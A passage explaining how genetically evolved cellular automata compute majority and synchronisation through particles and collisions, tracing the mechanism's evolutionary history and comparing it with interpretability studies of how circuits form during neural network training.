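The simplest case is a ring that has condensed into one block of W 0s and one block of B 1s (W for white and B for black, the colours in the group's diagrams). The blocks meet at two borders, a stationary β and an α that immediately splits into a γ and a μ. The γ moves left through the 0s and reaches the β after W steps, and the μ moves right through the 1s and reaches the β from the other side after B steps.

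If there are fewer 0s than 1s, the γ arrives first and the collision produces an η. The 0s are now gone, leaving only checkerboard between the η and the μ ahead of it. The η gains two cells on the μ at every step and catches it at step 2W. Both vanish, and the row is all 1s. If there are fewer 1s, the μ arrives first, and a δ catches the γ in the same way and leaves all 0s. The shorter block has at most 74 of the 149 cells, so this takes at most 148 steps, about half the time allowed.

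The rule compares the two blocks without any cell counting. Two particles cross the blocks at equal speed, so the one with less distance to cover arrives first. The order of arrival determines whether the collision produces an η or a δ particle, and that particle determines which state spreads. This is why Crutchfield and colleagues describe collisions as the places where decisions happen.

They also work out what information each particle carries about the starting row. α and β both mark a tie, because a short stretch centred on either border has as many 1s as 0s, so the nearby cells don't show which is in the majority. γ and μ carry the information about the tie outwards. The γ has 0s ahead of it and the μ has 1s, and since they move at the same speed, the point midway between them is still where the α was. An η means that 1s outnumbered 0s in that part of the starting row, and a δ means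 that 0s outnumbered 1s.

Das, Mitchell and Crutchfield explain in *A Genetic Algorithm Discovers Particle-Based Computation in Cellular Automata* why the tie signals can last. A region centred on one of them is half 1s, and the rule neither raises nor lowers the density of such patterns. The velocities are consistent with this. At every step, the γ turns one cell of 0s into checkerboard and the μ turns one cell of 1s into checkerboard, so on average the γ adds half a 1 and the μ removes half a 1. The number of 1s therefore stays the same until one block runs out, and the block that is left had the majority.

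Later measurements of information flow in one of the group's particle rules fit this interpretation. *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* reports that the fast particles transfer information across several cells in a single step. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* also reports markers of places where a region had identified its local majority.

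### When there are more than two blocks

A random row usually condenses into many blocks, and the comparisons run in parallel. One stretch of the row might contain, from left to right, a β, W 0s, an α, B 1s and another β. Another block of 1s lies to the left of this stretch, and another block of 0s lies to its right. With the α at position 0, the left β is at −W and the right β is at B.

The γ reaches the left β at step W, and an η sets off to the right. Its position at step t is

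−W + 3(t − W) = 3t − 4W.

The μ reaches the right β at step B, and a δ sets off to the left. Its position is

B − 3(t − B) = 4B − 3t.

The two positions both equal 2(B − W) when t = 2(W + B)/3. The η and the δ collide there and produce a new β, which is therefore 2(B − W) cells to the right of the original α. If W is larger than B, this number is negative and the new β lies to the left.

With W = 24 and B = 36 the sequence is:

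| Step | What happens | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the α splits | 0 |
| 24 | the γ meets the left β, giving an η | −24 |
| 36 | the μ meets the right β, giving a δ | 36 |
| 40 | the η and the δ meet, giving a new β | 24 |

Of the 60 cells between the old borders, 36 were 1s and 24 were 0s. Now 48 are 1s and 12 are 0s. Crutchfield and colleagues describe the result as a net gain of B − W cells for the 1s, which is 12 here. The gain occurs between steps 24 and 36, when the η is already spreading 1s and no δ is yet spreading 0s.

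The new β is identical to every other β and still marks a tie, so the result of the comparison is encoded only in its position. The block of 1s on the left has grown by 48 cells and the block of 0s on the right by only 12, so the 1s start the next comparison with an advantage. Das and colleagues describe the whole process as classifying local densities over a range that grows with time.

This case requires each block to be less than twice as long as the other. If B is more than 2W, the η catches the μ before the μ can reach the right β. The η and μ vanish, and so do the 0s between the borders, while the right β stays where it was. With W = 24 and B = 60, this happens at step 48. If W is more than 2B, the mirror image happens and the 1s disappear. If one block is exactly twice as long as the other, three particles meet at once, which the catalogue doesn't cover. The formula then puts the new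 β where the old one stands, so the β's position doesn't jump between the two cases.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Rule A almost always makes the row uniform in time, so its failures are nearly all wrong answers. Crutchfield and colleagues found two kinds.

In the first kind, the mistake happens while cells are reacting to their immediate neighbours, before there are any particles, so the balance is already wrong at the condensation time. One of their rows began with 48 per cent 1s. By step 8 it had condensed into blocks of 1s totalling 65 cells and blocks of 0s totalling 44, with the remaining cells between the blocks. The particle interactions then gave the correct result for those blocks, so the row became all 1s, which was the wrong answer for the original row.

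In the second kind, the row condenses with the right majority, but the blocks are badly placed. Another row began with 52 per cent 1s and condensed at step 8 into 65 cells of 1s and 61 of 0s. The blocks of 1s in the middle lay among 0s, which cut them off one by one. The 0s merged into a region large enough to beat the remaining 1s.

In an invented example, a ring of 149 cells contains blocks of 62 1s, 36 0s, 15 1s and 36 0s, in that order. The 1s have the majority by 77 to 72. But the block of 15 1s is less than half as long as the block of 0s on either side, so it vanishes by step 30. The ring then effectively has 87 0s against 62 1s, and it ends as all 0s.

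This happens because each comparison exaggerates the local result. In the example with 24 and 36 cells, a lead of 12 became a lead of 36. Exaggerating every local majority can reverse the overall one, and a longer row goes through more rounds of comparison in which this can happen. According to Crutchfield and colleagues, rule A's score falls as rows get longer because the second kind of error becomes more frequent.

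### Rule B and its unequal speeds

Rule B came from a different run of the search and uses much the same strategy with the 0s and 1s exchanged. It has stripes instead of the checkerboard, in a fixed pattern of 011 repeated.

| Particle | On its left | On its right | Velocity (cells per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 1s | 0s | splits |
| β | 0s | 1s | +1 |
| γ | 1s | stripes | 0 |
| μ | stripes | 0s | +3/2 |
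| η | 0s | stripes | +3 |
| δ | stripes | 1s | −3 |

The collisions are the same as rule A's, except that η and μ now leave 0s when they collide, and γ and δ leave 1s. The particles' speeds also differ, and this matters more. On a ring with two blocks, the β moves towards the stationary γ at one cell per step and crosses the 1s in B steps. The μ follows the β across the 0s but gains only half a cell per step, so it takes 2W steps to catch up. The 1s can therefore lose even when they are the longer block.

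Crutchfield and colleagues show this on a row with 52 per cent 1s, which rule B condenses into 85 1s next to 64 0s. The β reaches the γ after about 85 steps. They put the other meeting at about 103 steps, but the particles' velocities give 128 (64 cells at half a cell per step). Either way the β reaches the γ first, so the 1s are cut off and the row wrongly becomes all 0s by step 165. Rule A classifies the same starting row correctly. With blocks of 85 and 64 cells, its γ would need 64 steps and its μ 85, so the 0s would be cut off first.

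By the same arithmetic, the 1s win on such a ring only if B is greater than 2W, which means at least 100 of the 149 cells must be 1s. This tipping point of two thirds is also the density of 1s in the stripes. While the slow particles are moving, the stripes add one 1 per step as they spread into the 0s, and the advancing β removes one. The number of 1s therefore stays constant, as in rule A, but the comparison is now with stripes that have two 1s for every 0.

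The bias also appears when a stretch has a β at each end. The net gain for the 0s is then 2W − B, which is positive whenever their block is more than half as long as the block of 1s beside it. A block of 1s disappears if it is shorter than the block of 0s, whereas a block of 0s disappears only if it is less than a third as long as the block of 1s. Crutchfield and colleagues' velocities, formula and example all favour the 0s, so their one remark that the asymmetry favours high densities must be a slip.

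They attribute rule B's lower score to this asymmetry. The score at 149 cells is only about 0.01 below rule A's, which is surprising given so strong a bias. The early steps may compensate for some of the bias. The example row began with 77 or 78 1s and had 85 after condensation, which helps the 1s, the side that the particles put at a disadvantage. One row is weak evidence, though, and the gap between the two rules' scores widens on longer rows.

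### The right level of explanation

David Marr, who studied vision, separated three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information: what it computes (computational theory), how it represents its input and what steps it takes (representation and algorithm), and, at the lowest level, its hardware. Crutchfield and colleagues use this scheme to argue that the evolved rules are best explained at the level of particles, which they compare with three alternatives.

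One is the rule table, which is complete but, they argue, too low-level to help. They compare it to explaining how a pocket calculator finds square roots from the equations of motion for the charges in its silicon. The strategy comes from groups of entries acting together over many steps, not from any single entry, as the collision above illustrates. Still, the comparison slightly understates how useful the table is, since two of its bits are enough to show that a checkerboard survives.

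Another is the raw record of 0s and 1s, which they match with Marr's hardware level. Reading it is like looking through a long series of snapshots of the calculator's charges.

The remaining alternative is the record of inputs and outputs, which they place roughly at the level of computational theory. On 10,000 random rows, half of them with a majority of 1s, rule A was right on 81 per cent of the rows with mostly 0s and 74 per cent of those with mostly 1s. It took 81 steps on average to settle and never more than 227. These figures show how well the rule does, including a slight preference for 0s, but not how it reaches an answer.

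Particles belong to Marr's middle level. They represent facts about the starting row, and their movements and collisions are the algorithm. Crutchfield and colleagues think their method supplies three things that Marr's account left out: representations that arise from the system's own behaviour, a formal definition that removes the subjectivity from finding them, and a further set of dynamics, the collisions, that determines what the representations do.

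Comparing the two rules supports this view well. Their scores at 149 cells are almost equal, and nobody could tell from two lists of 32 hexadecimal digits that one rule needs a two-thirds majority of 1s on a two-block ring. A few particle velocities are enough to work that out. The group also used the particles to predict the rules' scores. In a lecture for Complexity Explorer, an online course site, Melanie Mitchell suggests that such descriptions apply beyond cellular automata, although her evidence there comes only from cellular automata.

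But two rules can share a catalogue and still perform differently. Das and colleagues found that the hand-designed GKL rule has the same three domains as a close relative of rule A, and the same particles, velocities and collisions. The relative's table, as Mitchell and colleagues print it, differs from rule A's in two of the 128 bits. At 149 cells, the GKL rule scored 0.816 but the evolved relative scored 0.769. Das and colleagues attribute the difference to asymmetries in the evolved rule that the catalogue doesn't include, such as those the group had described in earlier work.

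## Does the history of a mechanism help to explain it?

Rule A appeared in generation 64 of its run, and the group traced the line of rules that led to it. By running the ancestors on the same starting rows, they could see which parts of the mechanism each one already had. Crutchfield and colleagues describe six of them:

| Born in generation | Fitness | Performance | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
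| 7 | 0.50 | 0.500 | turns every row to 1s |
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.500 | the same, except on rows with very few 1s |
| 13 | 0.82 | 0.513 | expands blocks of 0s |
| 17 | 0.92 | 0.595 | usually compares neighbouring regions, with a bias towards 1s |
| 18 | 0.98 | 0.691 | compares them without that bias |
| 33 | 0.97 | 0.735 | no longer expands blocks of 0s |
| 64 (rule A) | not listed | 0.775 | makes fewer mistakes on rows with mostly 0s |

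Each fitness value comes from one sample of 100 rows and varies by about 0.02 between samples, so the dip from 0.98 to 0.97 is within the noise. In an earlier account of what is evidently the same run, Das and colleagues also saw little change in fitness after generation 18. Performance, which is measured on harder rows, still rose by another 0.084.

### From two default rules to block expansion

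The best rules of generation 7 gave the same answer to every row. One rule's table was mostly 0s and another's was mostly 1s. The program crossed them, taking the first 52 bits from the first table and the other 76 from the second. Rule tables list the neighbourhoods in binary order, and most of the first 52 contain more 0s than 1s. The child therefore tended to output 0 where 0s were common and 1 elsewhere. It still turned nearly every row to 1s, but it got the rows with very few 1s right.

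Das and colleagues attribute the later steps mainly to mutation. They explain these steps by the velocities of the 1s–0s border, which became rule A's β, and the 0s–1s border, which became its α.

| Generation | Velocity of the 1s–0s border | Velocity of the 0s–1s border | A block of 0s inside 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 | shrinks by 1 cell per step |
| 12 | 3/2 | 1 | shrinks by 1/2 |
| 13 | 1/2 | 1 | grows by 1/2 if it has at least six cells |
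| 16 | 1/3 | splits | competes with its neighbours, at a disadvantage |
| 18 | 0 | splits | competes on equal terms |

A block of 0s inside 1s has the 1s–0s border on its left and the 0s–1s border on its right. In generation 8 the left border is faster and catches the right one, so the 0s vanish. By generation 13 the left border is slower, so the block spreads until it fills the row. This reversal turned a default rule into a block-expanding rule and raised fitness to 0.82. Performance barely changed, because blocks are a poor clue when a row is split almost evenly between 0s and 1s.

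Most runs went no further. In *Evolving Cellular Automata to Perform Computations*, Mitchell, Crutchfield and Hraber describe the same early stages in almost all the runs they examined. They argue that specialising in one kind of block quickly raises fitness but stops the search from finding better rules, which have to treat 0s and 1s alike.

### From block expansion to rule A

The generation-13 rule makes three kinds of border where 0s meet 1s. One splits into a γ and a μ with checkerboard between them, as in rule A. The other two let the 0s spread, and if either appears anywhere, the whole row ends as 0s. Crutchfield and colleagues ran the rule on random rows with more 1s than 0s. It made a spreading border in 86 per cent of them, so it was wrong on at least that many. The generation-17 rule made a spreading border in 12 per cent.

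So the step to comparing regions was a change in how often each border appeared. Das and colleagues had described the splitting border as new in generation 16. According to the later analysis, it was already present in generation 13, but an older strategy overrode its effects.

The generation-17 rule still favoured 1s, because its β moved right at 1/3 of a cell per step. On a ring with one block of 80 0s and one of 69 1s, the γ and the β approach each other at 4/3 cells per step and meet after 60 steps. The μ gains only 2/3 of a cell per step on the β ahead of it and would take about 104 steps to catch it. The γ reaches the β first, so the 0s lose although they are the majority. By this arithmetic, the 0s win only if they outnumber the 1s by more than two to one.

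In the generation-18 rule, the β is stationary. The γ now needs 80 steps and the μ 69, so the 0s win. The rule's table differs from its parent's in three of 128 bits. Comparing the tables shows which bits changed, but the change in the β's velocity explains why performance rose by almost 0.1.

The generation-18 rule kept a remnant of the old strategy, since it still made a spreading border on 13 per cent of rows with a majority of 1s. By generation 33 those borders were gone. The group's particle model predicts the generation-18 rule's score less well than that of any other ancestor.

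The last step, to rule A, reduced a different kind of mistake. The generation-33 rule often condensed too much of a row into 1s before the particles formed. On one set of 10,000 rows, 62 per cent of its errors were on rows with mostly 0s, compared with 43 per cent for rule A. Together with the two rules' performance scores, these percentages imply that errors on rows with mostly 0s fell from roughly 1,640 to 970, while errors on rows with mostly 1s rose by less, from about 1,010 to 1,280.

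### The checkerboard that did nothing

Rule A needs its checkerboard to compare two regions. The pattern already appeared on some rows in generation 8, and the group tested whether it had any effect there. The two table entries that preserve a checkerboard, 42 and 85, lie on either side of the crossover cut at 52, so the generation-8 rule got one from each parent. The pattern seems to have been a by-product of the crossover.

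Flipping either entry, or both, stops the checkerboard from spreading. In the generation-8 rule, this changed neither fitness (0.61) nor performance (0.5). It made no significant difference in the generation-13 rule either. In the generation-17 rule, fitness fell from 0.92 to 0.86 and performance from 0.595 to 0.54. That drop in performance is more than half of the rule's advantage over guessing. Some of the drop may have another cause, because the altered entries also apply to cells outside any checkerboard. But the comparison needs both the γ and the μ, which are edges of the checkerboard.

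The velocities explain why the pattern was idle at first. In generation 8 the μ moved at one cell per step and the β ahead of it at two, so they never met. Once the β had slowed to half a cell per step, the μ could catch it and produce a δ. Das and colleagues concluded that the checkerboard played a major role from that point, generation 13, onward. But a catalogue can only show that a collision is possible, and an ablation is needed to show that it matters. The results of flipping bits contradict their conclusion, because at that stage the spreading borders still decided nearly every close case.

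Crutchfield and colleagues call the checkerboard an exaptation. They take the word from the palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba, and use it for a trait that has no adaptive value at first but acquires one later. So a visible structure may have no function. Anyone who knew rule A and saw a checkerboard in the generation-8 rule would probably have assumed that the checkerboard was comparing regions.

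All this is the history of one successful run, so it can't explain why so few of the other runs got past block expansion.

### What checkpoints revealed in a small network

Researchers can keep a similar record of a neural network by saving copies of its weights, called checkpoints, during training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used checkpoints to study small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the networks on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested them on the rest.

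The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its accuracy on these rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). This late jump is called grokking.

By then the network was adding numbers as if they were hours on a clock with 113 of them. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. The middle of the network combines the two inputs using the standard identities

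cos w(a+b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

For each possible answer c, the last part of the network then computes

cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) cos wc + sin w(a+b) sin wc.

This equals 1 when c is the right answer. A full turn of the clock doesn't change the cosine, so taking the remainder requires no separate step.

One frequency would not be enough, because at k = 1 an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The main network they analysed used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and an answer that is off by one scores about −2. Removing any of the five from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better.

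Nanda and colleagues then applied these ablations to the earlier checkpoints and measured the loss, which is the error that training reduces. Restricted loss is the loss with only the five frequencies left in the output, and shows how well the clock method works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those five frequencies removed, and shows how well the network performs without that method.

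| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls on training pairs, stays high on test pairs | falls | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat on both | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly on test pairs | levels off | keeps falling |

The ordinary scores did not change for 8,000 epochs, but the excluded loss rose, which showed that the network was relying less on memorised answers and more on the clock method, even for pairs it already got right. The circuit existed before test accuracy jumped. The jump came when weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero, removed the memorised answers. The generation-13 automaton similarly had borders that could compare regions, but an older strategy overrode them.

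These measures depend on hindsight, because the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the measures fit only small networks on one task, required a lot of manual work, and can't predict when a jump will come. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that other training settings can produce different circuits for the same sum. But the account suggests experiments. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) restricts networks so that they can't easily memorise, on the expectation that they will then skip the delay.

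### Following parts of language models through training

The best-known case in language models is the induction head. An attention head is a component that draws information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) while the model processes a later one. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head draws information from the token that followed the first A B, which helps the model predict C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, in the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, these heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. The models' ability to use earlier text improved sharply in the same period.

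The review also explains what checkpoints add to ablation. Removing an induction head from a finished model shows that an ability depends on the head now, but not that the ability arose because the head formed. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the head's formation during training, as Olsson and colleagues did.

A head's function can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. They found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, and they never saw the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the strongest function-vector heads harmed learning from examples about as little as removing random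 heads. Earlier ablations had made induction heads look more important because some of the heads they removed were also function-vector heads.

This resembles exaptation, but the checkerboard did nothing at first, whereas induction heads already had a use. Yin and Steinhardt only speculate that induction heads make the later mechanism easier to learn.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of reuse, from a much smaller model. A two-layer transformer received two labelled images of handwritten characters and had to label a third, which always matched one of them. It first learned to copy the label of the matching image. Later it switched to a strategy that used memorised pairings of characters and labels, though the label still had to appear in the prompt.

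To find out what had changed, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different checkpoints. When they took the second layer from the end of training and the first from any earlier checkpoint after the initial phase, the model behaved much as it had at that earlier checkpoint. So the second layer had kept the same function, copying a label to the output. The switch happened in the first layer, where heads stopped attending from each token to the previous one and attended to the token itself instead. They also found that the early strategy could emerge quickly only because the slow development of the later one was producing the parts they share.

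Circuits may form at different times in different kinds of model. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tests this by giving three architectures of about a billion parameters the same artificial induction task and comparing when their circuits appear. Pythia, a family of open models, includes 154 checkpoints for each model size for this kind of work.

Features are harder to follow than heads because researchers first have to find them. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a crosscoder, a separate small network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints. They estimated how much each feature helped the model to match verbs with their subjects at each checkpoint. In Pythia's one-billion-parameter model, accuracy on this task rose from about 50 per cent to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then levelled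 off.

The features kept changing after that. A detector for the singular noun "woman" had 55 per cent of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 10 per cent at 4 billion and 34 per cent at 286 billion. A detector for prepositions had 99 per cent of its effect at the last checkpoint. Detectors for grammatical classes tended to replace detectors for particular words. A mechanism can therefore change while the score stays level, as happened with fitness after generation 18.

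This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the flipped bits. Bayazit and colleagues chose the checkpoints, labelled the features by hand and approximated the effects instead of removing each feature in turn. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) warns against treating crosscoder features as ground truth. One common way of training crosscoders also penalises active features, which can make a shared feature look specific to one model. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids this method for that reason. Bayazit and colleagues used a penalty of this type, so some features that seem to appear or vanish may have been there throughout.

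### A population or a single path

Evolutionary search and ordinary network training produce new structure in different ways. The genetic algorithm kept 100 rules at a time, and the generation-8 rule joined parts of two tables that had never been used together. Ordinary network training changes a single set of weights in small steps, called gradient steps, without combining it with another set. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model moving through the space of possible weights, and notes that researchers can record every weight and every update. Singh and colleagues did something like crossover when they combined layers from different checkpoints, but only as a test.

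Some training methods do copy parts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies a 3-billion-parameter model that grew during training by duplicating only its own layers. At the end of training, most of its strongest induction heads were further-trained copies of early ones.

Writers who compare deep learning to evolution disagree about which biological process training resembles. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) likens training to selection from the random patterns in the initial weights, but without a source of new variation that would leave existing knowledge intact. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) compares training to how a body adapts during its lifetime.

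The history of a mechanism found by the genetic algorithm can include a period when it did nothing, because an idle structure doesn't lower fitness. Mutation leaves both checkerboard entries unchanged in about 97 per cent of offspring, whether or not they do anything, so the pattern could persist for generations before it became useful. A wholly idle structure is less likely to last in a network trained with weight decay, which shrinks weights that don't help to reduce the error.

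Comparing neighbouring stages is also harder in a network, because two successive checkpoints can differ in every weight, whereas the generation-17 rule differs from its child in three bits. But gradient steps are small, so a partly formed circuit can show up in a measure such as restricted loss long before it affects the score. In the evolved rules, by contrast, the β lost its remaining speed in a single generation.

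## How well did the particle account predict behaviour?

If particles do the computing in the evolved rules, a simulation containing only particles should succeed about as often as the automaton. The Santa Fe group built such a simulation, called the particle model. In their 1998 paper, Hordijk and colleagues compared its predictions with the measured scores of ten rules, five for the density task and five for synchronisation.

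### Running a row without its cells

The model takes two inputs from the automaton, the particle catalogue and a set of frequencies describing what rows look like at the condensation time. To measure the frequencies, the group ran each rule on 10,000 random rows and stopped each run as soon as the row had condensed. They then scanned the row with a filter that recognises particles as well as domains, and counted how often the filter made each transition.

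A run of the model then has five steps:

1. Draw a starting row. The program uses the filter as a generator, moving along 149 positions, choosing each transition with its measured frequency and writing down a domain or a particle.
2. Work out when each pair of neighbouring particles will meet. If an η at cell 10 moves right at 3 cells per step and a μ at cell 40 moves right at 1, they meet after 30/2 = 15 steps.
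3. Jump to the earliest meeting and replace the two particles with the result listed in the catalogue.
4. Repeat until no particles remain or the time runs out. The limit is the usual 298 steps minus the rule's average condensation time.
5. If no particles remain, a single domain fills the row. Count the run as a success if it is the right one.

The transition frequencies control the length of the blocks. If the filter reads another 0 in 95 per cent of cases while inside a block of 0s, the generator produces blocks of 0s that average 20 cells.

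Nobody tunes the model to a rule's score, so a close match can't come from fitting. But the model simplifies the automaton in five ways:

| In the automaton | In the model |
|---|---|
| The first steps turn a random row into domains and particles | Runs begin at the condensation time, from measured frequencies |
| Particles can be several cells wide | Particles are points |
| Three or more particles can meet at once | Only pairs collide |
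| A collision takes several steps | A collision is instantaneous |
| The phases of two particles determine what their collision produces | The program picks a result at random, with frequencies counted over 10,000 runs |

In the five density rules every collision has only one possible result, so the random choice affects only the synchronising rules.

Skipping the early steps leaves out a lot. The best density rule typically condenses at step 12, by which time any cell can depend on 73 of the 149 cells in the starting row. After 25 steps, every cell can have influenced every other. The generation-18 ancestor takes about 29 steps to condense, and six of the ten rules have average condensation times above 25.

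The model also doesn't include the original row, which determines the right answer to the density task. An earlier version therefore used two sets of frequencies, one from rows with mostly 0s and one from rows with mostly 1s. The 1998 paper doesn't mention this split, but its model would need something like it to tell right answers from wrong ones. Splitting the frequencies means that any mistakes a rule makes while condensing are already in the model's input data, so the particles have to explain only what happens afterwards.

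### The 1996 version and its random spacing

Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1996), in *Embedded-Particle Computation in Evolved Cellular Automata*, described that earlier version. It drew the number and types of particles from measured frequencies but scattered them along the row at random. They tested it on four rules, three of which reappear in the 1998 paper:

| Rule | Actual score | Predicted, random spacing (1996) | Predicted, measured spacing (1998) |
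|---|---|---|---|
| Best density rule | 0.770 | 0.590 | 0.769 |
| Generation-18 ancestor | 0.692 | 0.668 | 0.745 |
| Best synchronising rule | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.960 |

The best density rule here is the close relative of rule A that Das and colleagues compared with the GKL rule. When the particles were spaced randomly, its predicted advantage over guessing fell from 0.27 to 0.09, even though the catalogue was the same. Hordijk and colleagues explained that the distances between particles reflect the sizes of the domains, and this rule's strategy depends on those sizes.

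The particle account holds that the rule compares the lengths of blocks, so scrambling the lengths should reduce the advantage. Doing so while keeping every velocity and collision removed two thirds of it. This is some of the best evidence for the account, and it also shows how much of the 1998 model's success comes from the measured starting rows.

The fourth rule, an early synchronising rule, scored 0.180, and the model predicted 0.182. In this rule, two particles can approach each other in 14 different ways, which lead to four products. Picking collision results at random evidently did little harm to the predicted average.

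The two papers give different average condensation times for the three shared rules: 16 and 12 steps for the best density rule, 38 and 29 for the generation-18 ancestor, and 26 and 21 for the best synchronising rule. Neither paper explains the difference. The point at which the model starts to apply therefore depends partly on how the group measured condensation time.

### The scores of ten rules

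In 1998, the group measured each score as an average over ten sets of 10,000 runs, for both the automaton and the model.

| Rule | Actual | Predicted | Predicted minus actual | Relative difference | Average condensation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Density 2 (generation-13 ancestor) | 0.5145 | 0.5291 | +0.0146 | 2.8% | 15 |
| Density 3 | 0.5487 | 0.5405 | −0.0082 | 1.5% | 34 |
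| Density 4 (generation-18 ancestor) | 0.6923 | 0.7447 | +0.0524 | 7.6% | 29 |
| Density 5 (relative of rule A) | 0.7702 | 0.7689 | −0.0013 | 0.2% | 12 |
| Synchronising 1 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0 | 0% | 28 |
| Synchronising 2 | 0.3161 | 0.3316 | +0.0155 | 4.9% | 40 |
| Synchronising 3 | 0.5063 | 0.4923 | −0.0140 | 2.8% | 29 |
| Synchronising 4 | 0.9991 | 0.9655 | −0.0336 | 3.4% | 33 |
| Synchronising 5 | 1.0000 | 0.9596 | −0.0404 | 4.0% | 21 |

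The percentages are relative to the actual score, so the 7.6 per cent for the generation-18 ancestor is a gap of about five percentage points. The paper's figure of 1.4 per cent for the third synchronising rule is instead the gap in percentage points, and the relative difference is 2.8 per cent.

Two of the ten rows don't test the particle account. The first density rule scores exactly 0.5 with no variation between samples, as does any rule that turns every starting row of cells to the same state. The first synchronising rule scores zero because, as its catalogue showed, no collision can remove its β particles.

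In the other eight rows, the match is good but not exact. Judging by the spread between the ten sets, sampling error explains a gap of at most about 0.004. Only the gap for the best density rule is within that limit. The other seven gaps are real errors in the model, although most are small.

For the density task, relative differences also understate the errors, because guessing already scores 0.5. The generation-18 ancestor beats guessing by 0.192, but the model predicts 0.245, which is 27 per cent too high. For the generation-13 ancestor, the model predicts an advantage of 0.029, twice the actual 0.0145.

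### A collision that depends on timing

The best synchronising rule never failed in 100,000 runs, but its model failed in 4 per cent of runs. The catalogue helps to explain the difference. Besides the synchronised domain, the rule has a zigzag domain, in which 0001 repeats at one step and 1110 at the next.

| Particle | On its left | On its right | Period | Displacement | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
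| α | synchronised | synchronised, out of step | – | – | splits |
| β | zigzag | synchronised | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| γ | synchronised | zigzag | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| δ | zigzag | synchronised | 4 | −12 | −3 |
| μ | synchronised | zigzag | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| ν | zigzag | zigzag, out of step | 2 | −2 | −1 |

β and δ lie between the same two patterns but differ in how the patterns' phases line up, and the same is true of γ and μ.

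| Event | Result |
|---|---|
| α splits | γ and β |
| β meets γ | δ and μ (84%), or ν (16%) |
| μ meets δ | γ and β |
| μ meets ν | γ |
| ν meets δ | β |
| μ meets β | both vanish |
| γ meets δ | both vanish |

On a ring with two synchronised regions that are out of step, one 40 cells long and the other 109, both borders split. Zigzag spreads into each region from both ends, shortening it by two cells per step. The shorter region disappears at step 20, when the β at its left end meets the γ at its right end. This collision usually produces a δ and a μ, which move apart at three cells per step. The new region between them is in step with the longer one. At step 40 the δ and μ catch the slower particles ahead of them, all four vanish, and the whole row is synchronised. The rule compares lengths much as rule A does, with zigzag in place of the checkerboard.

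In the other 16 per cent of cases, the collision leaves a ν and no synchronised region. The longer region keeps shrinking until its own β and γ meet at about step 55. If that collision produces a δ and a μ, they can still synchronise the row. If it produces another ν, the run is stuck, because both ν particles move at the same velocity and never meet. The two results are independent in the model, so it gets stuck on 0.16 × 0.16, or about 2.6 per cent, of rings like this one.

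Hordijk and colleagues give two reasons for the model's low prediction. First, the zigzag repeats every four cells and the row has 149 cells, which isn't divisible by 4, so the automaton can never settle into a row of nothing but zigzag. The model can, because it ignores the spacing of the pattern, and they count those runs as failures. The second reason is the random choice of collision results.

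These two errors may have the same cause. The group's formula for collision products gives at most four ways for a β and a γ to approach each other (2 × 2 × 2 divided by 2 × 1), and for given phases these differ only in the width of the region between the particles. The two widths in the example have to fit a ring of fixed length, so one constrains the other. In the automaton, the timing of one collision therefore limits the timing of the next, and may rule out a second ν. The model makes its random draws separately, so it leaves out this constraint. The group expected the model to improve if it tracked phases.

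The fourth synchronising rule also has the zigzag domain, and the same explanation applies to its error.

### A pattern missing from the catalogue

The largest error, for the generation-18 ancestor, has another cause. According to Crutchfield and colleagues, this rule sometimes produces an extra pattern that lasts a long time before dying out. They had not listed it as a domain, so the filter treated rows containing it as not yet condensed and put the condensation time too late. The model then covered only the last stages of those runs, when the row was already settling on an answer, and it reached the correct answer more often than the rule does over whole runs.

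This error is harder to repair than a missing phase. Before the group can measure the starting frequencies more carefully, somebody has to decide what belongs in the catalogue, because a program can't identify a condensed row without it. This gets harder the more domains a rule has.

Particle width is also a problem for the account's predictions. In *Complexity by Subtraction*, McShea and Hordijk (2013) compared the particles of rules from generations 16, 18 and 63 of one run. The boundary between checkerboard on the left and 0s on the right was up to 11 cells wide in generation 16, seven in generation 18 and one in generation 63. Its period fell from four steps to two and then to one.

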